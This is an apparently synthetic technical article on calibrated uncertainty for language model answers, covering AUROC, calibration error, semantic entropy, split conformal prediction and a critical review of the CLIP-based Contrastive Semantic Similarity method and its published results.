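# Contrastive similarity and conformal prediction for calibrated uncertainty in language model answers

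## What calibrated uncertainty means for a language model's answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding program picks one. If the program picks at random according to those probabilities, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Some of them may be fluent but false, which researchers call hallucination, and their wording gives little sign of the error. Uncertainty quantification is the attempt to give each answer a number that tends to be high when the answer is wrong.

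The obvious way to get a number for a model's confidence is to ask the model, but its reply can be wrong. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave a wrong answer about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and, when the user pressed it, replied that it was "100% confident". Another way is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Contrastive encoders, networks that turn a text into a vector, offer one way to measure agreement. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can then turn the measurement into a rule with a stated error rate.

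Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia and gets Canberra six times (in six different wordings), Sydney three times and Melbourne once. An uncertainty score is any number computed from these sampled answers for which higher means less trustworthy. The spread in the answers can have several sources. Shorinwa and colleagues call uncertainty aleatoric when the outcome is itself random, as with a question about tomorrow's temperature, and epistemic when the model lacks knowledge that more training data could supply. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is GPT-4o mini giving 6 as the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, which is 5. Vague questions also produce spread, since several answers may be acceptable. Counting disagreements does not distinguish between these sources.

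### Ranking, calibration and coverage

People who call a score "good" or "calibrated" may mean any of three properties, and a score can have one of them without the others.

Ranking means that wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A second measure, AUARC, is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected when the most uncertain are rejected first.

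AUARC depends heavily on how often the model is right. If half the answers are right, a perfect ranking reaches only about 0.85, and a random one gets 0.5. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve scores on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, comparing 20 sampled answers per question for the scores that needed them. On German-to-English translation, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.479, slightly worse than chance, but an AUARC of 0.789. On writing email subject lines, the highest AUARC was only 0.439, from a score with an AUROC of 0.593. Differences in AUARC between tasks therefore reflect how accurate the model is on each task more than how well the scores rank its answers.

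Calibration, in the strict sense, concerns the values themselves. Here the score has to be a confidence between 0 and 1, with higher meaning more trustworthy, and among all the answers that get a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. Write $f(X)$ for the confidence on question $X$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected calibration error is then

$$\mathrm{ECE}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] - f(X)\,\big|\Big],$$

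the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of right answers at that confidence.

A small invented case shows how far apart ranking and calibration can be. A model answers ten questions, five rightly and five wrongly, and three different methods assign the confidences:

| Confidence on the five right answers | Confidence on the five wrong answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
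| 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0 |

The method in the top row ranks perfectly, since every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. But a user who read 0.92 as a 92% chance of being right would be wrong every time. The method in the middle row has no calibration error but is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, make the general point that a method that gives every question the same score, equal to the overall frequency of right answers, is perfectly calibrated.

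The ECE is hard to estimate when confidences vary continuously, because hardly any two questions share a value and there is no frequency to observe at each one. Practitioners therefore sort confidences into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The resulting binned error is never larger than the true ECE, but it can be smaller. With ten bins of equal width, all the answers in the top row fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where the average confidence is 0.94 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the binned error is 0.44 while the true ECE is 0.48. The gap can be much larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a confidence function whose ECE is 0.5 but whose binned error can be made as close to zero as one likes. They also prove that no method can give a useful upper bound on the ECE of a continuous score without assumptions about the data. The binned error can be bounded,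 however. With 1,000 independent test questions, adding about 0.08 to its measured value gives an upper bound that holds with 95% probability.

Coverage is a property of a rule built on the score. For example, the rule might return a set of candidate answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. The score need not be a probability, or even rank answers well. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that conformal prediction achieves the guaranteed coverage even when the scores are random noise. The sets are then random too, but large enough to contain the correct answer as often as required. A bad score therefore makes the sets larger while the error rate stays where it should be, so a paper that reports 90% coverage has not thereby shown that its score is good.

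### Measuring whether answers agree

Comparing answers as strings is inadequate. The six Canberra answers in the example are all worded differently, so a program that counts exact matches would count them as six different answers.

One remedy is to represent each answer as a vector and compare directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

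which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Whether a high value means "same meaning" depends entirely on the encoder, the network that produced the vectors.

A contrastive encoder learns from pairs that belong together. In each training step it processes a batch of pairs, and the training procedure pushes the two members of each pair closer while pushing members of different pairs apart. The usual objective is the InfoNCE loss:

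$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}.$$

$L$ is the loss, which training minimizes, and $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ represent the first and second members of pair $i$. The index $j$ runs over all the second members in the batch, so the denominator includes the true partner and $B-1$ wrong ones. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

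The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner out of the batch if one picks in proportion to the exponentials. For example, with $B = 3$, $\tau = 0.1$, and similarities of 0.8 for the true partner and 0.3 and 0.1 for the others, the probability is 0.99 and the loss for that item is close to zero. If one of the wrong partners also has a similarity of 0.8, the probability drops to one half and the loss rises to 0.69. With $\tau = 1$, the original similarities would give a probability of only 0.48, so training would keep adjusting an item whose true partner already had the highest similarity.

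A contrastive encoder learns to place close together the items its builders paired. CLIP learned from images paired with their captions, while other encoders learn from pairs of sentences. Contrastive Semantic Similarity (CSS), a 2024 method by Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, uses CLIP's text encoder to compare sampled answers. The loss has no term for truth or logical consistency, so an encoder may well put "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra" near each other because they share a topic and most of their words.

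Natural language inference (NLI) tests the logical relation between texts directly. An NLI model is a classifier that takes two texts in order and outputs the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The order matters because entailment can hold in only one direction. "Canberra, a planned city, is the capital" entails "Canberra is the capital", but the second sentence does not entail the first, because a capital need not be a planned city. Checking ten answers against one another in both directions takes up to 90 runs of the classifier, whereas an encoder needs ten, one per answer. Xia and colleagues consider this computation minor, because generating the sampled answers with the language model takes far more.

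Either tool supplies a similarity $a(r_i, r_j)$ between answers $r_i$ and $r_j$, and the simplest uncertainty score is one minus the average over all pairs. For $M$ sampled answers,

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j \ne i} a(r_i,r_j).$$

Of the 45 pairs among the ten answers, 18 name the same city. If the similarity is 1 for those pairs and 0 for the rest, $U$ is 0.6.

Semantic entropy sorts the answers into groups first. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. In their procedure, which Xia and colleagues summarise, two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. With $K$ groups $C_1, \dots, C_K$, the score is

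$$SE = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(C_k)\,\log p(C_k).$$

In the original version, $p(C_k)$ is calculated from the model's token probabilities for the answers in the group, scaled so that the groups sum to one. A later version, discrete semantic entropy, works for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, and sets $p(C_k)$ to the number of answers in the group divided by $M$. (Xia and colleagues print $K$ as the divisor, which must be a slip because the shares would not sum to one.) For the ten answers, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90 with natural logarithms. Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. If the Sydney answers also differed in phrasing, grouping by exact wording would give 2.30 here too, an error that grouping by meaning removes.

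An entropy of 0.90 has to be converted to a probability before calibration error can be measured, which can be done by fitting a curve from entropy to the frequency of right answers on questions with known answers. A more basic weakness is that these scores measure agreement, and a model's answers can agree but be wrong. Ten runs that all wrongly return Sydney give an entropy of 0. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, entailment-based scores did best on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On SimpleQA, whose questions were much harder for models of that time, accuracy did not improve as more of the answers rated uncertain by average NLI similarity or discrete semantic entropy were rejected. The same language model also decided which answers were correct in these experiments, so I would not rely on small differences between scores.

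### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which measures how badly the candidate answer $y$ fits the question $x$. For sampled answers, a natural choice is one minus the share of samples that give $y$. In the example, the score is 0.4 for Canberra, 0.7 for Sydney, 0.9 for Melbourne, and 1 for any city that was never sampled. This score is assigned to each candidate answer, whereas an uncertainty score such as semantic entropy is assigned to the whole question.

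The common version of the method, split conformal prediction, goes as follows.

1. Fix the nonconformity score, using no data from the next step.
2. Collect a calibration set of $N$ questions with known correct answers, and compute the score of the correct answer to each.
3. Choose the miscoverage level $\alpha$, the error rate that the user will accept. Sort the $N$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold $\hat q$. If the rank is larger than $N$, the threshold is infinite.
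4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With $N = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rank is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.7, the set for the Australian question contains Canberra and Sydney but not Melbourne.

This works because the unknown score of the new question's correct answer is equally likely to hold any of the 20 places when sorted with the 19 calibration scores. That assumes there are no ties and nothing distinguishes the new question from the old ones. The set misses the correct answer only if the new score is larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, which puts it in place 19 or 20. The probability of that is 2 in 20. Ties can only raise the coverage, and they will be common here because ten samples allow only eleven values of the score.

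The $+1$ in the rank accounts for the new question's own place in the list. At $\alpha = 0.1$ with $N = 10$, the correct threshold is the 10th smallest score. Using the 9th as "the 90% point" would give coverage of 9/11, or 82%. With eight calibration questions, the formula gives a rank of 9, but there are only eight scores, so the threshold is infinite and the method returns every possible answer. The method therefore needs at least nine calibration questions at this $\alpha$ to exclude any answer.

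Random variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Informally, nothing distinguishes the new question from the old ones. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. The conformal prediction guarantee requires only that the data be exchangeable. It holds for any distribution, even if the model is poor or the score is badly designed.

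The assumption is easy to break, though. Calibration questions from a trivia site are not exchangeable with new questions from hospital staff, and last year's questions are generally not exchangeable with this year's. A less visible failure happens in the first step. In one exercise, Angelopoulos and colleagues ask why the guarantee lapses when someone picks whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration set, then computes the threshold from that same set. Trying several uncertainty scores on the calibration questions and keeping the best raises the same problem, which can be avoided by choosing the score on separate data.

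The last step is harder for language models because it assumes that one can go through all the candidate answers. This is easy for an image classifier with a thousand labels. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) observe in *Conformal Language Modeling* that the possible text outputs are unbounded and that in practice one can only sample from them. If the correct answer is not among the samples, a threshold below 1 in the example cannot recover it. Later work uses the term matchability for whether the samples include a correct answer, and this limits the guarantee for any set built from samples.

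### What the 90% is an average over

The guarantee of split conformal prediction is marginal coverage:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{N+1} \in C(X_{N+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $X_{N+1}$ is the new question, $Y_{N+1}$ its correct answer and $C(X_{N+1})$ the returned set. The probability is an average over new questions and also over the calibration set that the user happened to draw.

The coverage guarantee averages over calibration sets, which matters when the set is small. If questions are independent and scores have no ties, the long-run coverage of a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution. With $N = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is about 0.065, and roughly one calibration set in twelve gives long-run coverage below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that coverage typically lies between 88% and 92% with 1,000 calibration questions, and they suggest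 using about that many for most purposes.

Marginal coverage is an average over questions, and more data does not change that. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population, where the prediction sets always contain the truth for the first group and never for the second. Marginal coverage is then exactly 90%. If the larger group were trivia questions and the smaller were questions about drug doses, a system could meet a 90% guarantee while failing on every dose question.

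Conditional coverage rules this out by asking for

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{N+1} \in C(X_{N+1}) \mid X_{N+1} = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for each question $x$. Without further assumptions no method can achieve this in general. A weaker version is achievable, in which the guarantee holds within each of a few groups stated in advance. One runs the procedure separately in each group, with its own threshold. The price is calibration data, since every group needs enough labelled questions of its own. Where that is too expensive one can at least measure the problem, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend reporting the lowest coverage found in any group, or among sets of any given size.

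### Three senses of "adaptive"

Statisticians who work on conformal prediction usually call a method adaptive if it returns larger sets for harder inputs. Papers on language models also use the word for at least three mechanisms with different guarantees.

An adaptive score adjusts a measure of disagreement using features of the answer clusters, such as how many there are. ACSE, a method for deciding when a model should abstain, uses such a score. All questions still share one threshold, and the ordinary marginal guarantee applies as long as the adjustment was fixed before calibration.

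An adaptive threshold replaces the single number $\hat q$ with a function of the prompt, $\hat q(x)$, so the cut-off can be stricter for a question about drug doses than for one about capitals. Methods that delete doubtful claims from long answers use this form. The aim is to get closer to conditional coverage, and how close they get depends on which features of the prompt the function can use.

Online methods update the threshold over time. After question $t$ the user learns whether the set missed the correct answer, writes $e_t = 1$ for a miss and $e_t = 0$ otherwise, and sets

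$$\hat q_{t+1} = \hat q_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. For scores that stay within fixed limits, the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ in the long run even if the questions drift and exchangeability fails. But this is a statement about the whole sequence, with no promise for any particular question in it, and it requires someone to supply the correct answer after each one.

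## From CLIP text features to an uncertainty score

Contrastive Semantic Similarity (CSS) modifies the method in *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023), which sampled several answers to a question, compared every pair with an NLI model, and computed uncertainty scores from a graph of the results. *CSS* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2024) kept the graph and its scores but compared the answers with CLIP's text encoder. The paper reported that this change made the scores better at ranking, but its ablations, which remove or replace parts of the method, leave it doubtful how much of the improvement is due to CLIP.

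### Three scores from one graph

Each sampled answer is a node in the graph, and the link between answers $i$ and $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$ equal to their similarity. NLI depends on the order of the two texts, so Lin and colleagues run the classifier both ways and average the results. They also give it the question with each answer, which helps with answers that mean little alone, such as "yes" or "the second one". The weights for $M$ answers form an $M \times M$ matrix $W$ with ones on the diagonal, because each answer is fully similar to itself.

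Averaging the two directions discards information, because a pair in which only one answer entails the other gets a middling weight. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists a later method that keeps the direction of each link, the Directional Entailment Graph of Da and colleagues.

The degree of an answer is the sum of its row in the matrix, $D_{ii} = \sum_j w_{ij}$. An answer that agrees with most of the others has a high degree. The degree score is

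$$U_{\mathrm{Deg}} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(M - D_{ii}),$$

which is one minus the average entry of $W$. It equals the simple average-disagreement score $U$ from the previous section multiplied by $1 - 1/M$, so the two rank questions identically when every question has the same number of answers. The ten answers about Australia's capital (six Canberra, three Sydney, one Melbourne) get 0.54 instead of 0.6. The graph adds nothing to this score, but degrees are also useful for judging single answers. Dividing an answer's degree by $M$ gives 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne, the same shares that supplied the nonconformity scores in the conformal example.

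The eigenvalue score estimates how many different meanings the answers have. It uses the normalised graph Laplacian,

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. An eigenvalue of $L$ is a number $\lambda$ for which $Lv = \lambda v$ holds for some non-zero vector $v$, the eigenvector. There are $M$ eigenvalues, all between 0 and 2.

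Suppose that the answers fall into $K$ groups, with positive similarity inside each group and zero similarity between groups. For any group, take the vector with entry $\sqrt{D_{ii}}$ for each member and 0 for every other answer. Multiplying it by $L$ gives zero. Each group therefore supplies one eigenvalue of zero, and all the other eigenvalues are positive, so counting the zeros counts the groups. Real similarities are rarely exactly zero, and Lin and colleagues use a softer count:

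$$U_{\mathrm{Eig}} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k).$$

An eigenvalue of zero adds 1 to the score, an eigenvalue slightly above zero adds slightly less, and anything above 1 adds nothing. If the similarity is 1 for answers that name the same city and 0 otherwise, the ten answers score 3. They would also score 3 if eight of them named Canberra and one each named Sydney and Melbourne, although the model would then be much more consistent. The degree score, by contrast, would fall from 0.54 to 0.34.

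Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors. One takes the $r$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and gives answer $i$ a position $e_i$ made up of the $i$-th entry of each. Answers with the same meaning land close together. The score measures how far the positions spread around their average $\bar e$:

$$U_{\mathrm{Ecc}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \|e_i - \bar e\|^2}.$$

The number $r$ must be smaller than $M$. With all $M$ eigenvectors, the score would be $\sqrt{M-1}$ whatever the answers were, because the eigenvectors form a complete set of perpendicular unit vectors. Ao and colleagues print the formula as though it used all of them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) specifies the first $r$ eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian, so the score can vary with the answers.

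### Replacing the NLI model with CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on about 400 million image-text pairs. CSS uses only the text encoder, in a small published version that outputs a vector of 512 numbers.

1. Sample 20 answers to the question from the language model.
2. Run each answer through the encoder to get 20 vectors.
3. For each pair of answers, multiply the two vectors entry by entry, which gives a new vector of 512 numbers.
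4. Reduce this vector to 64 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA).
5. Convert the 64 numbers to a single weight and enter it in $W$.
6. Compute the degree, eigenvalue and eccentricity scores from $W$.

The multiplication in step 3 is closely related to cosine similarity. If $u$ and $v$ have length 1, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{512} u_k v_k = \mathrm{sim}(u,v).$$

For example, in two dimensions, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have the entrywise product $(0.48, 0.48)$, which sums to their cosine, 0.96. The CLIP product vector likewise splits the cosine into 512 contributions. Going straight from step 3 to the sum would give an ordinary cosine similarity, and Shorinwa and colleagues describe CSS as a graph whose edges are these CLIP cosine similarities.

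But CSS applies PCA before computing the weight. PCA subtracts the average from a set of vectors, finds the perpendicular directions in which they vary most, and describes each vector by its coordinates along those directions. Ao and colleagues then obtain the weight "by projecting the similarity vector", but give no formula for the projection. Adding the 64 coordinates would not work because each PCA direction could equally well point the opposite way, so the signs of the coordinates are arbitrary. They also do not state whether they fitted PCA to pairs from one question or from the whole dataset. Two people who implemented CSS from the paper could therefore get different weights from the same answers.

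The running times in the paper are also puzzling. With 20 answers, an encoder needs 20 runs and an NLI model needs 380, so CSS should be faster. But Ao and colleagues report about 2.3 seconds for CSS and 1.2 seconds for the NLI method, and they describe these as times per text pair. At that rate, CSS would need more than seven minutes for the 190 pairs in a single question. The times are probably per question, because generating the 20 answers took 30 to 50 seconds and Ao and colleagues call the extra time for CSS minor.

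### Four answers with two meanings

Suppose a model gives four answers, two meaning Canberra and two meaning Sydney. An ideal comparison assigns similarity 1 within each pair and 0 across pairs. Every answer then has degree 2, so the degree score is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the eigenvalue score is 2, which equals the number of distinct meanings.

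Encoders seldom give such clean values, because short answers to the same question share a topic and often a sentence pattern. Suppose the cosine is 0.95 within pairs and 0.8 across them. Every degree is then $1 + 0.95 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.55$. The degree score falls to 0.11 and the eigenvalue score to 1.13, close to the value of 1 for four identical answers.

| Similarities among the four answers | Degree score | Eigenvalue score, normalised $L$ | Eigenvalue score, $D - W$ |
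|---|---|---|---|
| 1 within pairs, 0 across | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.95 within pairs, 0.8 across | 0.11 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 between any two | 0.11 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 1 between any two | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A high baseline is harmless by itself. If an encoder turned every ideal similarity $s$ into $0.8 + 0.2s$, all degree scores would shrink to a fifth of their size but keep their order, and AUROC and AUARC depend only on the order. The problem is that cosines also vary with wording. The row with 0.85 between any two answers could describe four loose paraphrases of "Canberra", yet it gets exactly the same degree and eigenvalue scores as the row with two conflicting cities.

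The tie between the eigenvalue scores is no accident. A matrix of cosines has no negative eigenvalues, which means that no eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian can exceed 1. The maximum in the formula then never removes anything, and the sum reduces to

$$U_{\mathrm{Eig}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{D_{ii}}.$$

With plain cosines (and positive degrees), the eigenvalue score therefore depends only on each answer's total similarity to the others. Two tight groups of answers get the same score as one loose group if these totals are the same. NLI weights do not have this restriction, and the weights that CSS produces after PCA may not either.

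The last column of the table concerns a discrepancy in the CSS paper. Lin and colleagues define the eigenvalue score on the normalised Laplacian, but Ao and colleagues print the unnormalised version, $L = D - W$. If every similarity is exactly 0 or 1, the two versions give the same score. Otherwise, the unnormalised version can make the score useless. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $D - W$ is at least $M$ times the smallest similarity between any two answers. With 20 answers and all similarities above 0.05, every eigenvalue except one is greater than 1, and the score is exactly 1. If this happened for every question, the AUROC would be 0.5.

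The published AUROCs for this score lie between 0.76 and 0.86, so the experiments cannot have combined the printed formula with ordinary CLIP cosines. Ao and colleagues most likely computed the scores with the normalised matrix, since they used the code that Lin and colleagues had released for their NLI baseline. They may instead have scaled the weights differently. Later papers that write out the eigenvalue score, including *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), use the normalised form. The mistake is easy to make because kernel language entropy, a related score, does use $D - W$. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) introduces $D - W$ for kernel language entropy and then uses the same symbol for the matrix in the eigenvalue score.

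### Results on LLaMA, OPT and GPT-3.5

Ao and colleagues tested CSS on the 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's OPT and LLaMA and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. These models are from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. The tests used 9,960 questions from TriviaQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, which the models had to answer from memory, and 7,983 from CoQA, where they could read a passage containing the answer. In the main tables, an answer counted as right if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by Rouge-L, was above 0.3.

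The table gives their results for the degree score, in percent. "Overlap" is a simple baseline, the average Rouge-L between the sampled answers.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | AUARC: overlap | AUARC: NLI | AUARC: CSS | AUROC: overlap | AUROC: NLI | AUROC: CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA | 57.6 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 77.6 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| TriviaQA, OPT | 25.6 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 76.5 | 83.4 | 85.8 |
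| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | 81.1 | 87.5 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 81.1 | 82.9 | 81.8 |
| CoQA, LLaMA | 56.0 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 75.7 | 77.5 | 78.7 |
| CoQA, OPT | 52.0 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 77.0 |
| CoQA, GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 87.0 | 68.7 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA | 19.3 | 35.7 | 34.2 | 36.7 | 76.7 | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| Natural Questions, OPT | 9.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 73.9 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
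| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 39.8 | 58.0 | 62.4 | 64.9 | 71.7 | 81.3 | 80.0 |

With the eigenvalue and eccentricity scores included, CSS has a higher AUARC than the NLI version of the same score in all 27 comparisons. The margin ranges from 0.2 to 3.4 points and averages 1.7, which agrees with the 1.5 to 2 that Ao and colleagues state. For GPT-3.5's answers to Natural Questions, CSS raises the AUARC from 62.4 to 64.9, which closes about a fifth of the gap to the 75.6 that a perfect ranking would have. On TriviaQA with LLaMA, where the perfect value is 89.6, CSS closes about a tenth of the gap.

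The AUROC results are less uniform. CSS is ahead in 22 of the 27 comparisons, and all five losses are on GPT-3.5 answering from memory. On TriviaQA, it loses with all three scores, by about one point each. On Natural Questions, it loses with the degree and eigenvalue scores, by 1.3 and 1.6 points, and is practically level on eccentricity. CSS has the higher AUARC on these same answers, which is possible because the two measures weight mistakes differently. The most trusted answers are kept at nearly every level of rejection, so they count in almost every accuracy that AUARC averages, while AUROC counts each pair of a right and a wrong answer once. CSS may have ordered GPT-3.5's most consistent answers better and the remaining ones worse.

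Word overlap is a surprisingly strong competitor. On Natural Questions with LLaMA, it has the best AUROC of any method. On CoQA with OPT, its AUARC is 73.15, just below the degree version of CSS (73.18) and above the other two versions. Word overlap may have an advantage here because it is also used to decide which answers are correct.

The main tables have no error bars. By a standard approximation, a single AUROC near 0.76 on Natural Questions has a sampling error of about one percentage point when the model gets a fifth of the questions right. The error of a difference between two methods is smaller because both are tested on the same questions, but it cannot be calculated from the published figures. At least one entry also looks wrong. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a baseline that counts distinct meanings has an AUARC of 81.07, which equals the accuracy, as expected from a random ranking,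 yet its AUROC is 68.20, well above chance.

In a second comparison, GPT-3.5 graded the answers from LLaMA and OPT. Ao and colleagues left out GPT-3.5's own answers because more than 95% of them were graded correct. CSS beat the NLI version in 17 of 18 cases, with an average AUARC gain of 1.2 points.

### Is contrastive training the cause?

Ao and colleagues attribute the gains to contrastive features, which they believe contain more information about meaning than an NLI classifier's output does. To test part of this claim, they replaced the output probabilities of the NLI model, DeBERTa, with its internal features. On TriviaQA with LLaMA, the AUARC changed by at most 0.04 points. With OPT, one score improved by 1.2 points, another improved by 0.3, and the third got slightly worse. If much useful information were missing from the output probabilities, one would expect a larger and more consistent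 improvement.

A more direct test compared CLIP with three other encoders, using eccentricity on LLaMA's TriviaQA answers, with GPT-3.5 as the grader and no PCA.

| Encoder | AUARC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 84.32 | 87.19 |
| BERT | 83.78 | 86.24 |
| Sentence-BERT | 83.72 | 87.02 |
| DeBERTa | 83.62 | 86.53 |

CLIP has the highest AUARC and AUROC, but its lead over the next best encoder is 0.54 points of AUARC and 0.17 of AUROC, on one dataset with one language model and no error bars. BERT learned mainly by filling in missing words. Sentence-BERT is BERT trained further on pairs of sentences to make the distances between its vectors reflect meaning. If training on pairs were what mattered, Sentence-BERT should clearly beat BERT. It does on AUROC, by 0.78 points, but it is marginally behind on AUARC.

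CLIP also differs from the other encoders in its training data, its architecture and how it condenses a text into one vector, so even a large lead would not show that contrastive training was the cause. A better comparison would include an encoder trained contrastively on ordinary sentences, such as SimCSE, which predates CSS. *Conjuring Semantic Similarity* (2024) reports average agreement with human judgements of sentence similarity across seven benchmarks, with scores of 76.3 for SimCSE built on BERT, 67.0 for a larger version of CLIP's text encoder, and 54.8 for BERT with its token vectors averaged. Contrastive training seems to help on these benchmarks, but these scores are no reason to prefer an encoder trained on captions.

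PCA may explain more of the gain than the encoder does. Ao and colleagues ran CSS on CoQA with the full 512 dimensions and with 64. The next table compares their eccentricity results with those of the NLI version.

| Method | AUARC: LLaMA | AUARC: OPT | AUARC: GPT-3.5 | AUROC: LLaMA | AUROC: OPT | AUROC: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 78.92 | 70.96 | 83.94 | 77.26 | 74.81 | 77.39 |
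| CSS, 512 dimensions | 80.17 | 71.04 | 84.23 | 77.28 | 74.92 | 77.45 |
| CSS, 64 dimensions | 80.83 | 71.36 | 87.34 | 78.40 | 76.70 | 80.04 |

Without PCA, CSS has a higher AUROC than the NLI method by 0.02, 0.11 and 0.06 points, which is negligible in practice. With PCA, the advantage is between 1.1 and 2.7 points. AUARC follows the same pattern for GPT-3.5, where PCA accounts for 3.1 of the 3.4 points gained. LLaMA is an exception, since CLIP improves its AUARC by 1.25 points without PCA, and PCA adds another 0.66. When GPT-3.5 grades LLaMA's answers on TriviaQA, the encoder and PCA each contribute roughly half of a 1.3-point gain.

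One possible reason PCA helps is that it subtracts the average vector. If most of each cosine is a baseline common to all pairs, as in the example with 0.95 and 0.8, subtracting the average would remove much of that baseline and leave the differences. That could work for any encoder, but the comparison of encoders used no PCA, so it doesn't show whether BERT or Sentence-BERT would have gained as much. Ao and colleagues chose 64 dimensions after seeing results on CoQA questions that also appear in the main tables. This probably inflates CSS's scores a little, although the results with 128 dimensions are at most half a point of AUARC lower.

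To settle the question, an experiment would need to give several encoders the same sampled answers, apply the same PCA and weight formula to each, and report confidence intervals. On the published evidence, CLIP features are a workable substitute for NLI in short question answering, but there is little support for the claim that they work because of contrastive training.

### Limits of a caption encoder

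CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, including a start and an end marker, and software that uses it typically truncates longer texts. This hardly matters for trivia answers of a few words, but two long medical answers that open with the same paragraph and end with opposite recommendations would get identical vectors. Their similarity would be 1, so the disagreement would not affect the score. A user could split long answers into sentences, but would then need a rule for matching the sentences of one answer to those of another.

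The encoder also learned from captions, which mostly describe visible things. Ao and colleagues raise this concern and respond by comparing the encoder with BERT and the other encoders. That comparison covers trivia answers, many of which are names of people, places and works that could well occur in captions. It is weaker evidence for legal or medical text, where two answers may differ by a condition or a dose.

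Negation may be a particular problem for CSS. "The drug is safe during pregnancy" and "The drug is not safe during pregnancy" share nearly all their words. Captions seldom state what is absent from a picture, so contrastive training on them puts little pressure on an encoder to place such sentences far apart. If a model gave each answer in ten of twenty samples, CSS could rate it as fairly consistent. An NLI model has a class for contradiction and should do better on this pair. Ao and colleagues did not test such pairs.

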